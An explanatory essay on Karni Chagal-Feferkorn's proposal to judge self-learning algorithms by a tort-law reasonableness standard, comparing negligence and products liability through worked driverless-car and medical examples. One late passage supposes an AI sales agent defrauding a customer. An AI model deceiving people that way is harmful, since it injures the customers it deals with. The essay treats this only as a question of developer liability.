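# Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's "How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?"

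## Negligence, defective products and the question the article asks

*How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), by the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, was published in volume 27 of the *Michigan Technology Law Review*, starting at page 213. It is an article on tort law, the rules under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever is responsible for the injury. Chagal-Feferkorn asks how a court could decide whether a self-learning algorithm that caused harm had acted reasonably. Such an algorithm learns from data how to make decisions, without a programmer supplying every rule. She proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, modelled on the test that courts already apply to people.

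American courts usually apply negligence law when a person causes an accidental injury, and have mostly turned to products liability when a machine does. Chagal-Feferkorn's question arises from this difference.

### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four things: that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that there was real damage. A driver who runs a red light on an empty street has breached a duty but owes no compensation, because nobody was harmed. Even a driver who hits a child darting out between parked cars may owe nothing if he was driving carefully.

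Most of the argument in a negligence case is about breach, which the court decides by comparing the defendant's conduct with that of the reasonable person, an imagined careful person in the same circumstances. Lawyers commonly trace this figure to an English case of 1837, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, as Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues recount in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025). The defendant had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had followed his own best judgment. The court held that his best judgment was not the standard. Under California's standard instruction, jurors must still decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A physical disability counts as part of that situation, but poor judgment generally does not. A doctor is compared with a competent member of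 the profession.

The instruction leaves open what makes care reasonable, and legal theorists have never agreed about it. Some base reasonableness on what people usually do. Courts give weight to custom but do not treat it as decisive. The 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case concerned American tugboats that had no working radios and lost their barges in a storm that broadcast forecasts had predicted. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owners because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

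Hand also gave his name to a second view, that reasonable care means taking the precautions that are worth their cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, he put the idea as an inequality. A defendant who leaves out a precaution has failed to take care if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury without it, and L the size of the loss if the injury happens. Some invented figures show how it works. A delivery firm could fit a van with a reversing sensor for $300 a year. Without the sensor, the van has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of injuring someone, at a cost of $500,000. P × L is then $500, more than the $300 the sensor costs, and the firm is careless if it does without. That assumes the sensor removes the whole risk. If it would prevent only half of the accidents, the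 expected saving drops to $250 and the firm may leave it out.

Scholars disagree about how far courts reason this way. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists all three quantities as primary factors but does not adopt the inequality. The tort scholar Benjamin Zipursky has pointed out that jury instructions do not mention the formula.

Other theorists think this calculation is the wrong test, because the firm keeps the $300 while a stranger behind the van bears the risk. For Arthur Ripstein, reasonable conduct reflects terms that everyone could accept as free and equal persons. Gregory Keating likewise distinguishes the reasonable from the merely rational. On such a view, the firm must be able to justify the risk to the person who bears it, and saving itself money may not be enough of a justification.

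The three views can lead to different conclusions about the same van. If no delivery firm fits sensors, custom favours the defendant, but the firm may still be negligent under the Hand formula, and the question of what it owes the pedestrian remains. Judges have also disagreed about whether ordinary opinion determines what is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that evidence from real people about how they would have behaved is irrelevant, because the court must apply a legal standard. Yet ordinary opinion may be more consistent than that ruling implies. Tobia and colleagues surveyed 2,351 people in ten countries and found a common core in judgments of reasonableness across languages and legal systems. That core matters in practice in the United States, where lay juries often decide negligence cases.

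### Products liability and its three kinds of defect

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof of fault. In *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019), Chagal-Feferkorn links its rise to mass production. Someone who bought from a local craftsman had a contract with him and could sue on it. Mass production put distributors and shops between maker and user, and courts at first refused to let people sue a maker they had no contract with. An English court rejected an injured man's claim for this reason in 1842, after a mail coach collapsed. New York's highest court dropped the contract requirement in 1916, in a case against the Buick Motor Company. By 1965 the second *Restatement* had a broader rule, under which anyone who sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition is liable for the physical harm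 it does to the user, even if the two have no contract.

The rule is partly meant to be fair to victims. Manufacturers invite the public to rely on their goods, and they can insure against injuries or spread the cost through prices. The rule also gives them a motive to make safer products, and they know more about the risks than their customers do. The opposing worry is that heavy liability will slow innovation, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

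What the claimant has to prove depends on the kind of defect.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a brake hose that left the factory with a crack. In most states liability for these defects is strict, which means the manufacturer pays even if it took every possible care.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan, present in every unit. Courts used to ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Most states have since moved to a risk-utility test, under which courts ask whether a feasible alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks at a cost that the added safety justified. The manufacturer does not have to choose the safest possible design. A Texas court remarked in 1974 that the law does not require a change that adds little safety, makes a car ugly and adds "a small fortune" to its price.

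A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or to alert users to a hidden danger.

Much of products liability depends on reasonableness, as negligence does, although it is commonly described as liability without fault. That description is accurate for a manufacturing defect such as the cracked brake hose. But the risk-utility test for design defects weighs costs against expected harm much as the Hand formula does, and the duty to warn requires only reasonable warnings. Chagal-Feferkorn notes that design and warning claims make up most products litigation and that both have moved back towards negligence. She also expects harm by algorithms to fall mostly under design, since a coding problem is present in every copy of the software. A person injured by an algorithm will therefore seldom benefit from truly strict liability.

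Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. American courts have disagreed about whether information is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat an encyclopaedia of mushrooms as one, although readers had relied on it and eaten poisonous mushrooms. Other courts applied products liability to faulty aeronautical charts. Chagal-Feferkorn thinks algorithms could well qualify, because companies often mass-market them, they often come inside physical devices, and their errors can kill.

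She has more difficulty with the word "defect", because self-learning systems act on probabilities and a sound decision can still cause harm. In her example, a medical system is certain that a patient has a disease from which 99 people in 100 recover without treatment, while the hundredth dies. Treatment has serious side effects. She scores a needless treatment as 10 units of harm and a death as 100. Over 100 patients, treating everybody causes 990 units of harm to people who would have recovered anyway, and treating nobody causes 100. The system should therefore advise against treatment, even though about one patient in 100 will die as a result. When that happens, the system has still worked properly and made the choice its users would want.

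Chagal-Feferkorn does not rule out products liability here. Ordinary products can also do harm without being defective, as worn-out tyres do, and a system that calculated its odds without using critical information available to it would probably count as defective. Still, the example shows that a bad outcome proves little. Courts are used to this problem in malpractice cases, where a patient's death does not establish malpractice and the court must examine the decision as it stood when the doctor made it.

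### One crash, two lawsuits

Both the 2021 article and her earlier work start from harms that either a person or a machine could have caused. Suppose a car turns left at dusk and hits a cyclist. If a person was driving, the jurors ask whether a careful driver would have seen the cyclist and waited. Most of them drive, and the evidence is familiar: the light, the speed, and whether the driver was looking at a phone.

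If software was driving, the cyclist's lawyers will probably sue the manufacturer, and they will have to show a defect, which in practice means a design defect. They must identify a feasible alternative, perhaps another sensor or a different way of training the system, and show that the gain in safety would have been worth the cost. This takes engineers, access to company records and a lot of money, even though the cyclist's injuries are the same as if a person had been driving.

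Negligence and product liability can lead to different outcomes, and either can be more favorable to the claimant. A human driver who looked properly but missed a cyclist in the glare is not liable, whereas a manufacturer whose software missed the same cyclist may be liable if an inexpensive change would have prevented it. But if a machine makes a turn that any juror would call careless in a person, the claimant may get no compensation because they cannot point to a better design.

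The cyclist could still sue for negligence, arguing that the developer (the company that designed, trained and tested the system) tested it badly, or that the owner neglected its upkeep. But such a claim concerns what the developer or owner did, perhaps months before the crash. Whether the left turn was a reasonable decision is not at issue, though a jury would consider that first if a human had been driving.

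In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), Chagal-Feferkorn wrote that different rules developed for algorithms because lawyers had always regarded them as "mere tools" in human hands. The results can be anomalous, for example when a physician and a medical algorithm could each have given the same wrong diagnosis. The anomaly grows over time. In her 2019 article, she cites the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith on car accidents, which in the past often involved both a faulty part and a speeding driver. Once software makes all the driving decisions, the human share of the blame shrinks and more of these cases become disputes about products.

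Others had noticed the mismatch before 2021. Ryan Abbott suggested that courts might compare a driverless car's actions with those of a reasonable human driver. Jane Bambauer wanted regulators to treat certain medical applications much as they treat doctors. The European Parliament went further in 2017 and suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the damage they did. According to Chagal-Feferkorn, no one had explained how a judge would apply a reasonableness test to an algorithm or what the analysis should contain. She wants the test to serve the usual aims of tort law, safety and compensation, without discouraging useful technology.

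### The article's place in her work

*The Reasonable Algorithm* made the general case for holding algorithms to a reasonableness standard. It has the same title as Chagal-Feferkorn's doctoral project, as listed by the Center for Cyber Law & Policy at the University of Haifa. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* addressed the prior question of which systems should stay under products liability, and based its answer on the purposes of that law rather than on how autonomous a system is. Two chapters followed in 2020 in Woodrow Barfield's *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*. Chapter 22 covers when algorithms that cause damage warrant legal treatment of their own, and chapter 23 covers applying a reasonableness standard to them.

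Catalogues disagree about who wrote chapter 23. The publisher's table of contents credits chapters 22 and 23 to Chagal-Feferkorn, but the web pages for both chapters name only Barfield. Chapter 23 is called *Tort Law* (2020) on its page. Barfield edited the whole volume, so the website most likely shows the editor's name in place of the author's, and the table of contents is the better guide.

In "How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?", the last piece in the sequence, Chagal-Feferkorn considers whether reasonableness suits self-learning algorithms. She concludes that it generally does, then sets out a standard for courts to use. She follows the same steps in the draft dated 17 April 2020 and in the version the Michigan journal printed in 2021.

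## How the article would judge an algorithm

A court needs a reasonableness test only for algorithms that products liability handles badly. In 2019, in *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?*, Chagal-Feferkorn examined which algorithms those are. She observed that lawyers have always treated an aircraft autopilot as a product, yet many see a driverless car as closer to a human driver, and she wanted to know where the line between the two falls and why. She used "thinking algorithms" to mean self-learning algorithms that differ enough from ordinary products to need different legal treatment.

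### Why she rejects autonomy

Earlier answers mostly relied on some form of autonomy. The European Parliament looked for robots that sense and adapt to their surroundings, and Ryan Abbott for machines that work out for themselves how to complete a task.

Chagal-Feferkorn replies that machines have adjusted themselves to their surroundings for centuries. Some old windmills automatically poured in more grain as the wind rose. A Roomba robot vacuum replaces a person, chooses its own direction and arguably cleans better, but she sees little need for a separate branch of tort law to cover it.

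Autonomy is also hard to measure. One scale has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts on its own and ignores the human. Other scales measure how well a system handles unexpected situations, or whether it has anything like awareness. The same device can move along a scale during one journey. Drivers treat satellite navigation as a suggestion near home but tend to follow it without question in an unfamiliar city. A military drone may find targets by itself and still need a person's permission to fire. A court that accounted for these differences would need a matrix of scores, weighted differently for each kind of product, and the result would often fall somewhere in the middle.

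Chagal-Feferkorn's more basic objection is that even a clear score would measure only autonomy, so a court still would not know whether applying products liability to the system would do any good. She therefore starts from the purposes of products liability and looks for features of a system that obstruct them. She considers safety and compensation the main purposes. She treats avoiding a chilling effect as only a competing interest, but includes it because it has shaped the law so much.

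### Safety and the four stages of a decision

Liability can make a system safer only if the developer (she writes "manufacturer") can foresee what the system will do and change it. Chagal-Feferkorn begins with an extreme case, an imagined "robo-doctor" that replaces a physician entirely. Its developer would have to prepare for countless combinations of symptoms and medical history, allow for false readings from other devices, and decide which new studies to trust. Doctors disagree with each other, so whatever treatment the machine chose, a claimant could probably find an expert who preferred another. And a robo-doctor that considered every rare disease before answering, to be cautious, might be too slow to use.

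Chagal-Feferkorn compares two older machines with more sophisticated counterparts. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and three died. One of its software bugs made it miss any change the operator entered during an eight-second window. Its counterpart is a future machine that learns from past cases and calculates a dose for each patient. The second pair is an ordinary satellite navigation device and Waze, an app that plans routes using drivers' live reports.

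Chagal-Feferkorn analyzes these systems using the "OODA loop", the military strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, whose stages are observe, orient, decide and act. Even an electric drill completes the loop in a trivial sense, since it detects a button press, checks the safety lock and starts drilling. Her test is therefore how many stages a system performs in a way that humans have not fully dictated.

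Observing means gathering information. The Therac-25 received only what its operator entered. A learning machine might choose its own sources, including journals its developer has never heard of, and its own variables, even the day of the week a patient left hospital. Waze is a mixed case. Its developer cannot control what millions of drivers report, and some may lie to keep traffic out of their streets. But live reports also let Waze detect a closed road that an old map would show as open.

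In the "orient" stage, the system weighs that information. A developer that sets the weights can foresee how the system will treat the evidence, even if the system has the computing power to do calculations no human could. The developer can't foresee this when the system learns the weights from experience, as the radiation machine would in judging how much an allergy or a disputed new study should count. Waze is closer to an ordinary product at this stage, because its developer can decide in advance how many reports of a new road Waze needs before it sends anyone there.

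Then the system has to decide. In Chagal-Feferkorn's example, the radiation machine compares two options. The first succeeds 90% of the time and causes 3,000 units of harm when it fails. The second succeeds 80% of the time and causes 1,000 units when it fails. The expected harm is

first option: 0.10 × 3,000 = 300

second option: 0.20 × 1,000 = 200

The first option works more often, while the second does less harm on average. If the units stand for a patient's pain, we can't choose between them by arithmetic. The machine's confidence may also be 95% in its figures for the first option and only 70% in those for the second. Somebody has to decide how much this difference in confidence matters, and when the machine should stop and call a human.

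A developer that settles these questions in advance keeps control. But patients in a trauma unit could die while the system waits for a human, and if the machine already outperforms doctors, handing decisions back to them makes the results worse. The pressure to give up control is therefore greatest where decisions are urgent and the machine is good at them. Waze cannot wait for a human either, but it can avoid a doubtful road by choosing a longer route, whereas medical systems often have no comparable safe option.

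The last stage, acting, raises few problems. A surgical robot that only carries out movements and does not learn is as predictable as any other product unless it has a bug.

A developer may be unable to foresee a particular decision, but it can still work on safety by running the system through thousands of test cases and restricting where people use it. Chagal-Feferkorn allows for something similar when she discusses measurement. A developer that can measure its system's failures can try one design after another and keep the best, even if nobody can explain why it works better.

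### Measurement, innovation and compensation

Some failures are easy to count, such as a driverless car's accidents per mile. Others can be counted only partly. If an algorithm advises on bail, officials can count the released defendants who broke the rules, but not the jailed defendants who would have followed them. The effect of a new radiation machine on survival may take years to appear. Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that products liability is better at encouraging safety where the results are measurable.

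Her worry about innovation also begins with foreseeability. A developer that cannot predict its system's decisions cannot easily predict its legal costs, and may delay the product or charge more for it. As a precedent, she cites two economists, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who argue that liability made one childhood vaccine so expensive that too few people received it. Developers may also make a system easier to defend without making it better. The radiation machine's developer could pick all its sources and fix most of its weights, which would make the machine more predictable but would not necessarily improve patients' outcomes. Any loss of innovation matters most when the system already outperforms people. This part of her case is largely a forecast, and she notes the opposite forecast, that safer machines will lead to fewer accidents and so to fewer claims.

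In her argument, victims have more need of products liability when a system is new and unpredictable, because insurers may refuse to cover it or charge a great deal. That need falls as insurers collect data on claims, though this could take a long time for medical systems.

The expense of suing works in the other direction. American injury lawyers usually take a share of the award as their fee, so they turn down cases that would cost too much to prove. A suit over a Roomba that caught its sleeping owner's hair, as happened in South Korea, would need a software expert. A suit over a robo-doctor's treatment would probably need a physician as well. In the studies the article cites, claimants kept only 37% to 57% of what defendants paid.

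### Counting plus signs

Chagal-Feferkorn then reduces the analysis to eight questions. A plus sign marks each "yes", which is a reason to doubt that products liability suits the system. A question mark means the answer is uncertain or depends on the situation.

| Question | Roomba | Autopilot | Driverless car | Robo-doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are success rates impossible to measure? | | | | |
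| Does it handle more than two OODA stages? | | | + | + |
| Does it choose what type of information to collect? | | | ? | + |
| Does it choose its own sources? | | | | + |
| Do its sources change constantly? | | | | + |
| Does it replace professionals in a complex field? | | ? | ? | + |
| Are its decisions a matter of life and death? | | + | + | + |
| Must it decide in real time? | | + | + | ? |
| **Plus signs** | **0** | **2** | **3** | **6** |

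The autopilot scores lower than the driverless car because it collects a fixed set of readings, such as altitude and wind speed, and processes them in a fixed way. The car meets obstacles that nobody listed for it and has learned for itself how to interpret them. The robo-doctor gets a question mark for real-time decisions because there is time to call a human during an annual check-up but not in an emergency.

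The fewer plus signs a system has, the more comfortably it can stay under products liability. Chagal-Feferkorn names no cut-off and calls the result inconclusive. A high score also doesn't prove that a reasonableness test should apply instead, since lawmakers could choose something else, such as no-fault insurance. She was more definite in 2018, arguing that algorithms which replace professional judgment should generally face the reasonableness standard.

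The count is simpler than a matrix of autonomy scales, but it has some of the same problems. The driverless car gets three plus signs and two question marks out of eight, which puts it in the middle, where she complained that autonomy scores were no use. Three of the questions concern what the system does independently, so autonomy still has a large influence on the total. Every plus sign counts the same, whether it stands for life-and-death decisions or for changing sources. Because there are no minus signs, the count cannot reflect her own point that unpredictability can make products liability more necessary to victims. She does not score Waze, a traffic application, but on her description it would earn at least two plus signs, for results that are hard to measure and for real-time decisions, which puts it level with an aircraft autopilot.

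Her approach still has one clear advantage over the autonomy scales. Anyone who disputes a plus sign has to argue about the purpose of products liability, which is the question a court or legislature needs to answer.

### The standard proposed in 2021

In 2021 Chagal-Feferkorn moved from the threshold question to a test of whether an algorithm was reasonable, which other scholars had not written. The following account is based on the published abstract, which gives the aims of her standard but not the steps for applying it.

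Chagal-Feferkorn examines how algorithms differ from people, for better and for worse, and concludes that a reasonableness standard generally suits algorithms. The standard she proposes takes those differences into account rather than simply replacing the reasonable person with an algorithm in the existing test.

Chagal-Feferkorn describes several of the differences in her 2019 article. An algorithm can take in more information than a person could read in decades, and can weigh probabilities that no human could. But it may rely on false reports or on another machine's faulty readings, and it can struggle in new circumstances. Her example is Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River after losing both engines. In her view, flight software would apparently have crashed the plane. A standard that allowed for such differences would presumably require more than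 human care from software in some tasks and less in others. The dispute over benchmarks is about how to set that level.

The 2019 article also helps to explain why reasonableness might suit these systems. It extends the point of the medical example, that a sound decision can still do harm. Suppose a system must choose between a 99% chance of a scratch, which counts as 1 unit of harm, and a 1% chance of a death, which counts as 100. Over 100 cases, the scratches add up to 99 units and the death to 100, so the system should choose the scratch. It will then injure almost everyone it deals with, even though each decision is correct. A lawsuit that begins with a search for a defect is a poor fit for such a system, and Chagal-Feferkorn suggests that a framework that assumes no defect might be more efficient. She does not say there that she means reasonableness, but it would fit the description,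 since the court would examine the choice the system made with the information it had.

The obstacles she described in 2019 give some idea of how well a reasonableness test could serve compensation, innovation and safety.

Compensation looks like the most promising of these aims. If the court judges the decision itself, the claimant may not have to identify a better design and might not need a software expert. In a medical case, the physician's evidence would still be necessary. Developers would also benefit, because they would owe nothing for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They would still have to guess which decisions a court would find unreasonable, so the uncertainty that discourages innovation would be reduced but not eliminated.

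Safety is more difficult. Chagal-Feferkorn objected to products liability because developers of learning systems often cannot foresee or control what those systems do, but the same objection applies to any rule that makes developers pay, including a reasonableness standard. Her remarks on measurement partly answer it, since a developer that pays for bad decisions has a reason to keep changing the design until there are fewer of them, even if it doesn't understand why the changes worked. That could work well for cars, but much less well for systems whose mistakes nobody can count.

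### Only a person can be negligent

Many lawyers would object to judging an algorithm by reasonableness at all. An algorithm can't be careful or careless, the threat of damages can't deter it, and it has no money to pay them. Chagal-Feferkorn acknowledged in 2018 that most writers who had touched on the idea had dismissed it.

Chagal-Feferkorn replies, in part, that it would be anomalous to apply different rules to a wrong diagnosis depending on whether a physician or an algorithm made it. This is a good reason to want similar rules for patients misdiagnosed by either, but it does not show that an algorithm can be at fault.

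In 2019 Chagal-Feferkorn described proposals like her own as judging whether a system was reasonable in order to decide whether its manufacturer is liable. The court examines the algorithm's decision and, if it was unreasonable, makes the developer pay damages. The algorithm itself is not a defendant and owes nothing.

The law already makes some people pay for what others do, and Chagal-Feferkorn lists the comparisons scholars have drawn with employers and employees, parents and children, and owners and their animals. Employment is the most useful comparison, because an employer can owe compensation for an employee's careless driving even if it chose and trained the driver well. But an employee can be negligent and a dog cannot, which makes the dog more like an algorithm. Yet courts that hold the owner of a dangerous dog liable do not usually ask whether the dog behaved reasonably.

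Chagal-Feferkorn could also draw some support from the negligence test, although she does not make this argument in these texts. The haystack case showed that honestly doing one's best is not enough, so the test depends less on the defendant's state of mind than the objection assumes. A critic can answer that courts hold people to the standard because people can understand it and try to meet it. If so, "negligent algorithm" can only be shorthand for an inadequate decision that somebody else must answer for.

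The developer would normally be the one to pay, though in 2019 Chagal-Feferkorn left open whether manufacturers should remain liable under every alternative to products liability. The European Parliament raised the option of having its "electronic persons" pay through compulsory insurance, but the money would then have come from whoever paid the premiums. Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) set out to adapt tort law's "distinctly human notion of fault" to algorithms, and it also left companies to pay.

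Making the developer pay deals with the problem that an algorithm has no money, but a developer who was careful, and so would owe nothing under ordinary negligence law, may have to pay if the court looks only at the algorithm's decision. The developer's liability would then be strict, even though the test for the algorithm came from negligence.

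## A driverless car crash judged by three benchmarks

How often a careful developer would have to pay damages depends on which benchmark the court uses. The court could compare the algorithm with a careful human or with another algorithm. It could also set aside the algorithm's decision and compare the company that built it with a careful developer. The following example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much the results can differ for a single crash.

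A driverless car turns left in clear daylight and hits a cyclist. Any attentive human driver would have seen her and waited. But over 10 million km, a careful human averages 20 crashes, the car's software 10, and the best rival software 5.

The car can crash less often than people do and still make mistakes that people would not. Suppose it has ten crashes, and a careful human would have avoided four of them, including this one. The other six would have happened to anyone, so the human has those too, plus fourteen that the software avoids because it reacts faster and watches every direction at once, for a total of twenty.

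| Benchmark | Judging this left turn | Judging the overall record |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human | Unreasonable | Reasonable (10 crashes against 20) |
| Best rival software | Unreasonable if the rival would have waited | Unreasonable (10 against 5) |
| Careful developer | Depends on how the company built and tested the car | Depends on the same facts |

Courts judge people by the particular act, so a driver who hits a cyclist can't escape liability by pointing to thirty years without a crash. The case for using the overall record is stronger when the driver is software, because one program drives the whole fleet and a change that prevents one crash can cause others. The developer might prevent all four avoidable crashes by making the car hesitate at junctions. If other drivers then ran into the back of it six times, total crashes would rise from ten to twelve. Courts would usually blame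 the drivers behind, so a developer held liable for each decision separately could save money by making the roads more dangerous. Judging the overall record removes that incentive, but it leaves the cyclist without compensation because the car avoided harming other people.

Chagal-Feferkorn's own standard seems closest to the human benchmark, adjusted for how algorithms differ from people and applied to the algorithm's decision. But the abstract of her 2021 article does not name a benchmark or rule out considering what other software can do.

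### A careful human

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would consider both the machine's safety record and what it did in the crash. In his view, suppliers are probably strictly liable when their machines injure someone, while a person who causes the same injury is liable only if careless. This gives companies a reason to keep using people even where machines are safer. If a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would therefore hold it liable only in negligence, and the court would examine what the machine did, not how the company designed it. The supplier would still pay any damages.

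In the invented case, the record would qualify the developer to be judged under the negligence test, but the left turn would fail that test. Over 10 million km, the developer would pay for four of the ten crashes, while strict liability could make it pay for all of them.

Proving that a machine is safer takes a lot of driving. Over 3 million km, a careful human would have six crashes on average. If crashes happen independently, an equally safe car would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Over 10 million km, it would have ten or fewer only about 1% of the time. So a new system might spend its first few million kilometres under strict liability, which is when Abbott's concern about discouraging safer machines matters most.

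Abbott's premise is also questionable. Most claims over driverless cars would allege a design defect, and liability for such defects is seldom truly strict, so a person's liability and a machine's differ less than he assumes.

Mark Geistfeld's benchmark is more generous to developers. He suggests that there should be no liability if a driverless car is at least twice as safe as human drivers, according to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024). The hypothetical car just meets that threshold, so the cyclist would get no compensation for a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided.

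A human benchmark is both too strict and too lenient for the same car, because people and software fail in different situations. The developer is liable for one strange mistake even if the car is much safer than human drivers. But it isn't liable if the car hits a pedestrian on an unlit road whom no human could have seen, even though the car's sensors should have detected them. A defender of the benchmark can reply that courts already adjust the reasonable person to the situation and expect more of a doctor than of a passer-by, so they could ask what a careful driver with the car's sensors would have done. The defender can also argue that, in fairness, the cyclist should be able to expect the same care whether a person or a program is driving.

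Abbott expects the comparison to reverse eventually. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead, he would judge human drivers against them, so people could still drive, but at their own risk. On the invented figures, a careful human would become liable for the fourteen crashes that the software avoids, even after doing everything a person could to prevent them.

British law also uses a human benchmark, though for a different purpose. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Officials use these principles when deciding whether to authorise a type of vehicle, so overall safety matters more than any single turn. The invented car's type might well be authorised despite the car harming the cyclist.

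In Britain, she could get compensation without winning an argument about benchmarks. A 2018 statute makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible. In June 2025 the government announced plans to begin pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to fully implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027.

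### Another algorithm

Comparing the car with its rival avoids the differences between people and machines. In a 2017 passage that Choi quotes, Bryant Walker Smith predicted that product claims over automated driving would depend on whether a human driver or a comparable automated system "could have done better" in the same circumstances. The cyclist can meet that test without the rival, because a human would have waited. The comparison with the rival becomes important in crashes that no human could have avoided.

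Much then depends on what counts as comparable. Ten crashes against five looks decisive, but the two cars may have driven on different roads. Suppose both programs crash 1.5 times per million km in cities and 0.25 times per million km on motorways. The first car does 60% of its driving in cities and the rival only 20%. Their overall crash rates per million km are

first car: 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.0

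rival: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5

The rival's record is twice as good even though the two programs are equally safe on every road. A court would have to match the records for roads, weather and traffic before relying on them, and do the same with the figures for human drivers.

Engineers could avoid the statistics by feeding the recorded sensor data from the crash into the rival's software to see whether it would have waited. This test is also imperfect, because the rival's car may carry different sensors and might have approached the junction more slowly.

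The best system is the wrong standard even when the comparison is fair. It would make every developer but one negligent all the time. If courts compared individual decisions, the best system's developer could lose cases too. Suppose the first car has ten crashes and its rival has five. If the rival would have avoided seven of the first car's crashes, the other three would have happened to both cars. The first car would then have avoided the rival's remaining two, so each developer could lose a lawsuit by comparison with the other.

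Negligence law doesn't require anyone to be the best; a doctor only has to match a competent colleague. A court could therefore ask only whether the first developer should have adopted whatever made the rival safer, and use the Hand formula again to decide. If the rival's technology accounts for the whole difference in crashes, it would prevent 0.15 crashes on average over a car's 300,000 km life. At $200,000 a crash, that is worth $30,000, so a sensor would be worth fitting if it cost $10,000 but not if it cost $50,000. This is a sensible way to use the rival as a benchmark, but it comes close to an ordinary design-defect case and would cost the cyclist about as much to prove.

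Comparing the car with average software would be easier on developers. It would also excuse a whole industry that had been slow to adopt a needed precaution, as the tugboat companies had been with radios.

Both benchmarks rise as systems improve. If the rival halves its crash rate next year, the first car will look worse without having changed. Courts would have to decide which date's benchmark to apply. They judge a driver's care at the moment of the crash, but in design cases they often consider what was feasible when the manufacturer sold the product. Neither approach suits software well, because the developer can update cars that are already on the road. A rushed update can itself cause crashes, so a fair rule would have to give developers a reasonable period to test updates and catch up. Abbott accepts a rising benchmark and would eventually hold computers to the standard of other computers.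 He expects them to cause so little harm by then that the rule would mainly affect human drivers.

### A careful developer

Choi criticises scholars who treat an AI system as a person and those who treat it as a product, because both groups look at a finished black box and pay little attention to how people made it. Training produces the model automatically, but people choose its structure, learning method and training settings, and collect and prepare the data. They test the result and, if it is unsatisfactory, change the settings or the data and train again. A court can examine each of these choices, along with the decision to release the system.

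The cyclist's case would then depend on facts that nobody at the junction could see. If the developer's simulations had shown the car turning across cyclists and the company released it anyway to meet a deadline, that would be careless even with a good overall record. If the company had tested thousands of similar turns without a failure, it may have taken reasonable care, and the cyclist would then get nothing, although the car did the same thing in both cases.

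How much care a developer owes is a separate question. Jurors in an ordinary negligence case can reject customary practice as too lax, but in a malpractice case they can decide only whether the professional departed from it, and a minority school of thought can count as customary. Choi thinks this deference to custom is justified when the work requires judgment under scientific uncertainty, some bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society depends on the service. He thought AI development in 2024 leaned towards meeting the first two conditions but did not meet the third. He compared it to early aviation. When flying was neither common nor essential, American law treated it as ultrahazardous and imposed strict liability for crashes.

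Choi therefore favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply professional custom where experts disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. In the hypothetical case, the developer would have to pay under strict liability, however carefully it had worked. Under professional custom, it would owe nothing if its testing with cyclists matched accepted practice among developers. Under ordinary care, a jury could still decide that all developers had tested too little.

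Choi's case for strict liability rests on the claim that society can do without AI services, which has quickly become less convincing. By 2026, when Ramakrishnan discussed developers' liability in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, AI models had begun being used as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives. His paper is about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and it classes the software that drives a car as a "narrow" model.

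Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, while most earlier scholars preferred other rules. He favors it partly because it covers more kinds of conduct than products liability, which mostly concerns commercial sale or distribution. A developer can also cause harm by using a risky model internally or by failing to protect it from theft. Another reason is that a model may benefit many people who pay the developer nothing, and a court can consider those benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm without getting credit for the benefits, and might hold back useful capabilities.

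Ramakrishnan's defence is qualified, because existing negligence law would leave some victims without a remedy. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer usually has no claim, since the duty of care seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. Some scholars would make developers answer for a model's own "torts", much as employers answer for their employees', and Chagal-Feferkorn's proposal works similarly. Ramakrishnan thinks this approach has serious conceptual and practical problems when applied to foundation models. He would instead widen the developer's own duty to include taking care not to release an agent that does things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. His version compares the agent with a human only to define what the developer must guard against. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction.

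The cyclist has a strong objection to judging only the developer. If a human driver had made that turn, she would have been compensated, but she may get nothing if the company was careful. Supporters of the developer benchmark can answer that only the company can take care, and that a turn across a plainly visible cyclist often points to poor testing. That doesn't help her when the testing was good. A legislature would need something like the British insurance rule to cover those cases.

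Liability can also discourage developers from looking for risks, because whatever they find may become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan considers this problem serious enough to want government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work in advance.

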